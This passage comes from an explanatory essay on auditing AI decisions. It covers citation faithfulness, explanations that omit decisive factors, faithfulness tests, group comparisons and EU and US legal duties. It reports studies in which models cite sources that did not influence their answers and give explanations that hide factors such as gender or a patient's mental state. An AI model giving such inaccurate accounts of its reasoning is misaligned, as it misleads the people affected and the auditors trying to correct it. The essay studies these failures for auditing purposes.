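The finding that highlights speed up checking but make people miss more errors also rests on one study, with 63 students. It still deserves attention because highlighted facts from the input are more like a model's cited evidence than web links or retrieved documents are. None of these experiments gave moderators, lawyers or clinicians a label from their own work along with the passages a model had quoted from a long document to support it. An organisation that plans to rely on such reviewers would have to run that test itself, and should include a group who see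 the label and the document but no quotations.

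## What supporting evidence cannot show about a decision

A reviewer who has found the quoted passage in the document, applied the decision rule to it, searched for anything that overturns it, and concluded that the label is right may still know very little about how the model decides. The passage may have had no influence on the label, and the model may apply the rule more harshly to some people than to others. How much these limits matter depends on what the audit is for.

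### The citation may have had no influence

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model received the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. In their example, a model says that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a page that supports this. The output is the same whether the answer came from that page or from the model's training.

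The definition suggests two tests. If the citation is faithful, changing the relevant information in the document should change the answer or make the model rely on something else. Adding an irrelevant document should make no difference to the citation, as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues used the second test on Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer questions from sources:

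1. They gave the model real users' questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia, and collected its answers and citations.
2. From each answer they took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. They added that phrase to the end of another document. This was either a random document, one that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, or one that it had cited for something else.
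4. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document for that phrase.

The citation could be checked only when the model repeated the phrase, which it did in 63% to 70% of cases. In those cases, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 55% if the model had cited it for something else, and 57% if it was relevant but uncited.

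Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but that figure is the highest of three results for one model. It measures how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, not how many of the model's ordinary citations had no influence. Khan and Bhuyan later estimated that only about one in seven citations was unfaithful.

The experiment is good evidence that Command R+ often chooses citations by matching words. But a careful reviewer would reject most of these citations, because a stray phrase at the end of a document doesn't support anything. The page that names Berlin is a harder case because she would accept it, and the experiment provides little evidence about how common such cases are. It also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, since the model could have taken an answer from the right document and then cited the wrong one.

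Some systems write an answer first and search for sources afterwards. Those sources can't have influenced the answer, so no experiment is needed to test whether they did. An auditor should ask the developer whether a system works this way.

### When a testable reason is enough

A citation without influence is mostly harmless to a moderator who only has to decide whether a comment broke the rules.

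*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) argues for treating a model's explanations as arguments that people evaluate, rather than as faithful accounts of its reasoning. A medical system, for example, could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The person affected by a decision can also respond to the argument. If a platform removes a comment and quotes the words "You are an idiot" as evidence, the user can reply that she was reporting what someone had said to her, and a second moderator can check whether she was.

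Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. I think this is compatible with the earlier claim, despite the apparent contradiction, because people use explanations in different ways.

Someone who changes her behaviour because of an explanation is relying on the model, unlike a moderator who checks the quoted reason against the comment itself.

Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan and quotes two late payments from the applicant's file. The payments were late, and the lender's rule allows refusal on those grounds, but the model refused her because of her postcode. She pays every bill on time for a year, applies again, and the model refuses her again. The explanation misled her about what to change, and it would also mislead a developer who tried to correct the model by changing how it treats late payments.

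### Factors that the explanation leaves out

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse. One was an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was very good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else unchanged, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills or character in more than 80% of trials and age in more than 60%, but never gender.

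Quotations wouldn't have solved this problem. The model could have quoted a passage about the younger applicant's problem-solving skills in the first version and one about the older applicant's compassion in the second. Both quotations would be real, and both qualities are good reasons to hire a nurse. A reviewer who saw only one version would have no reason to object.

Matton and colleagues looked for such omissions systematically. They had GPT-4o list the facts in a question and rewrite the question with one fact changed or removed. They collected 50 answers to each version and estimated how much each fact affected the answers. They calculated the correlation between a fact's effect and how often the explanations mentioned it. A high correlation means the explanations mostly mention the facts that affect the answers.

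| Model | 30 questions about social stereotypes | 30 medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The individual cases are more informative than these estimates, which are too uncertain to rank the models because each set has only 30 questions. GPT-4o's medical score, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.65.

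In one of the stereotype questions, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the question is which of them is incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that they couldn't tell, and the two GPT models explained that the men's behaviour was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, the GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help, although his behaviour was just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth had apparently made them cautious, probably because of safety training, and their explanations left this out. An explanation can therefore omit a factor that makes a model more careful, as well as one that biases it.

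GPT-3.5 also showed a bias on the same question. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, it became more than twice as likely to choose the man who had asked for help, now the rich one.

One of the medical questions describes a young woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, refuses food and insists she is fat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to choose a long-term treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on its choice, with a score of 0.32, where 0 means no effect. Its explanations never mentioned her mental state, but nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which scored only 0.07 and 0.10. A doctor might think it reasonable for the patient's mental state to affect the treatment, but couldn't have learned from the explanations that it did.

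These models came out in 2024 or earlier, but newer models' explanations can also omit a decisive factor. Mayne, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), in which a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue straight, and its stated reason was to avoid active measures because the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

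### Explanations still help to predict behaviour

Despite such cases, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations are informative on average. They tested 18 models on yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to resign. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question that differed in one or two details, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. The measure is

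gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictions are 70% accurate without the explanation and 79% accurate with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%, which means the explanation removed 30% of the errors. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

Mayne and colleagues also checked whether the explanations contained anything an outsider couldn't have guessed. They replaced each one with an explanation by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points for the other model families. So the models seem to have some self-knowledge that others lack, but roughly nine tenths of the gain came from having any sensible reason for the answer. An auditor who only wants to predict the model's behaviour can use explanations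 from either source, but the gain doesn't prove that the model has reported its own reasoning.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading: all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In questions about people's income, these failures were no more common when the person's sex, race or age changed, but they were more common when education or occupation did. This suggests that the failures came mostly from poor descriptions of complicated judgments, rather than from concealed prejudice. The gain was only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% for questions about diabetes. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average like theirs may not be enough where a single failure is dangerous.

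Their explanations were in the models' own words. A quotation would probably help less, because it gives a fact without the reasoning that connects it to the label. But an auditor can still use it to predict the model's other decisions. If a model rejects one applicant and quotes a gap in her employment, it should treat the same gap the same way in other applications.

### Real reasons, unevenly applied

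Suppose an employer uses a model to screen job applications and allows it to reject anyone with an unexplained gap in employment. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, all with such a gap. The model rejects 60 applicants from group A and 40 from group B, and each time it quotes the dates that show the gap.

A reviewer reads all 100 rejections and passes every case, because every quotation is real and every gap is a permitted ground for rejection. Yet the model rejected applicants from group A one and a half times as often as applicants from group B. If both groups had the same chance of rejection, a difference this large would occur by luck less than 1% of the time. However carefully the reviewer reads each file, she can discover this difference only by comparing the groups.

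The difference still doesn't prove that the model used a different standard for each group, because the length of the gaps may also matter. The table shows how many applicants the model rejected in two situations that would both produce 60 rejections in group A and 40 in group B.

| | A, long gap | A, short gap | B, long gap | B, short gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same standard** | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 |
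| **Different standards** | 50 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The model may apply the same standard to both groups, rejecting everyone with a long gap and nobody with a short one, while long gaps happen to be more common in group A. The auditor may still object to the employer's rule, for example if the gaps in group A are longer because its members more often care for relatives. Alternatively, the two groups may have equally long gaps, but the model rejects some people in group A for short gaps and excuses some long ones in group B.

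To tell these situations apart, the auditor has to compare applicants with similar gaps, including those the model accepted. She can use the quotations to identify which weakness to look for in the accepted files. If the model accepted an application with the same gap, the gap can't fully explain a rejection.

She can also test the cause by taking the ten rejected applicants from group A with short gaps, changing the details that reveal their group, such as their names, and running the model again. If the model now accepts them, those details probably caused the rejections. If it still rejects them, it may be inferring their group from something she didn't change, such as a school or a neighbourhood. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when facts are correlated like this.

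### Tests of internal faithfulness disagree

Testing internal faithfulness directly avoids relying on plausible quotations, but the tests often give conflicting results. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank ran several of them on the same 11 models and five tasks. A small Llama 2 model judging pairs of sentences passed between 1% and 65% of cases, depending on the test.

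Part of the reason is that the tests measure different faults. The 65% comes from inserting words into the input and, if the answer changes, checking whether the explanation mentions them. The 1% comes from suggesting an answer in the prompt and checking whether the suggestion influences the model without the model acknowledging it. GPT-2, a much weaker model, passed the suggestion test 100% of the time on the same task because it didn't react to suggestions. It passed none of the tests that cut its reasoning short, because its answer stayed the same, which suggests the answer didn't depend on the reasoning. The models are old, and some did worse than chance at the task, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. But an auditor still needs to know which faithfulness test a model passed to interpret the result.

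Changing the input can also affect the label for irrelevant reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a model's output. An auditor should therefore try some harmless edits as well as repeating the original prompt. If rewording a sentence changes 8% of the labels and changing the applicant's name changes 9%, she has no reason from this test to think that the name matters.

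Better measurement wouldn't remove all the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight measures of faithfulness in a common mathematical form. The measures differed in which altered inputs they used, which responses counted in the explanation's favour, and how they combined the results. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on what the explanation is for, and illustrate this with notices telling people why a lender refused them credit.

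In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The notice to the applicant can list only two reasons. A method from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo splits the joint effect equally, 2 points to each factor, so the notice lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the heavy use alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the file overstated the applicant's use of credit, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

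The method correctly describes how the score divides among the factors, but the applicant is more likely to want to know which correction would help her most.

### A true account of the model can be wrong about the world

Even a perfect test of internal faithfulness would not show whether a model works the way the world does. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) consider scientists who train a model to predict a phenomenon and then study the model to learn how the phenomenon works. The scientists can check that the model's predictions match what happens and that the explanation matches the model, but neither check compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works. Oh and Jin conclude that even a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation can't establish what causes the phenomenon.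 It can suggest a hypothesis, which the scientists then need to test with other evidence.

The argument also applies to decisions about people. Suppose a model accurately predicts which tenants will fall behind on their rent, and a faithful explanation shows that it relies on how often they have moved house. This doesn't show that moving makes people miss payments, because insecure work might cause both. If it does, a landlord who believes that frequent movers are careless with money is wrong about the tenants, even though he knows what the model uses. To defend a decision with a claim about the world, he needs evidence for that claim, whether or not the model relied on it.

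### What the law requires

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about them. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

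A quotation with the relevant rule could supply some of those elements, but it wouldn't explain the system's role, such as whether a person reviewed the output before the organisation acted on it. The article doesn't explicitly require the organisation to explain which inputs influenced the model, but it would be odd to call a passage a main element of the decision if it influenced no person or system involved.

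The high-risk systems include some used in employment, education and access to essential services. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that an amendment moved the application date for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026 and that the amendment postpones only certain obligations and categories of system. This leaves some doubt about when Article 86 applies, because it gives individuals a right but covers only decisions that use high-risk systems. Organisations should get legal advice on the date before assuming they can wait until December 2027.

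Moderation falls under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act, which has applied generally since February 2024. Article 17 requires hosting services to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove content. It must include the facts the service relied on, any use of automated means in the decision, and why the content breaks the law or the service's terms. Quoting an insult can explain why a comment breaks the terms. But if the model removed the comment because of the writer's dialect and found the insult afterwards, presenting the insult as the fact behind the decision would be misleading.

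The US credit rules come closest to requiring internal faithfulness. According to the official interpretation that Shanklin and colleagues quote, a lender's stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender can't leave out a principal reason. It doesn't have to explain how each factor counted against the applicant. The rules are meant partly to discourage discrimination, which they couldn't do if lenders could substitute an innocent reason for the real one.

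In 2025, the US regulator withdrew guidance confirming that these duties apply to complex algorithms, but the duties remain. A 2026 rule also removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its unequal results, even without intent. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, and comparing outcomes across groups can help a lender find out whether its model does so.

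### Which check answers which question

The table matches three checks to the questions they can answer, using the 200 job applications as an example.

| Question | Check | Result for the job applications | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were there grounds for this decision? | Evidence review: read the quotation and its context under the rule | All 100 rejections pass | Whether the grounds influenced the model, and whether it accepted others with the same weakness |
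| Would a different fact have changed the decision? | Changed-input test: alter the fact and run the model repeatedly | If the standards differ, hiding an applicant's group may reverse her rejection | Whether clues that the auditor left in place also matter |
| Does the system treat groups alike? | Comparison of outcomes: compare similar files from each group, including accepted ones | 60 rejections against 40 overall, which similar gaps may or may not explain | Which individual decisions would have been different |

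An evidence review is usually enough for a moderator handling one appeal. A lender that has to state its actual reasons also needs changed-input tests, and an employer responsible for fair hiring needs to compare outcomes as well. The employer could start with the comparison, since it requires only the labels, the applicants' groups and the facts that matter under the rule. If similar applicants from different groups get different labels, the employer can use changed-input tests to look for the cause.

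Comparing outcomes across groups requires knowing who belongs to each group, and an organisation may not have that information. A platform, for instance, may not know which users speak a particular dialect. The comparison also needs enough cases. If the model rejected 12 of 20 applicants from one group and 8 of 20 from the other, the rates would again be 60% and 40%, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.
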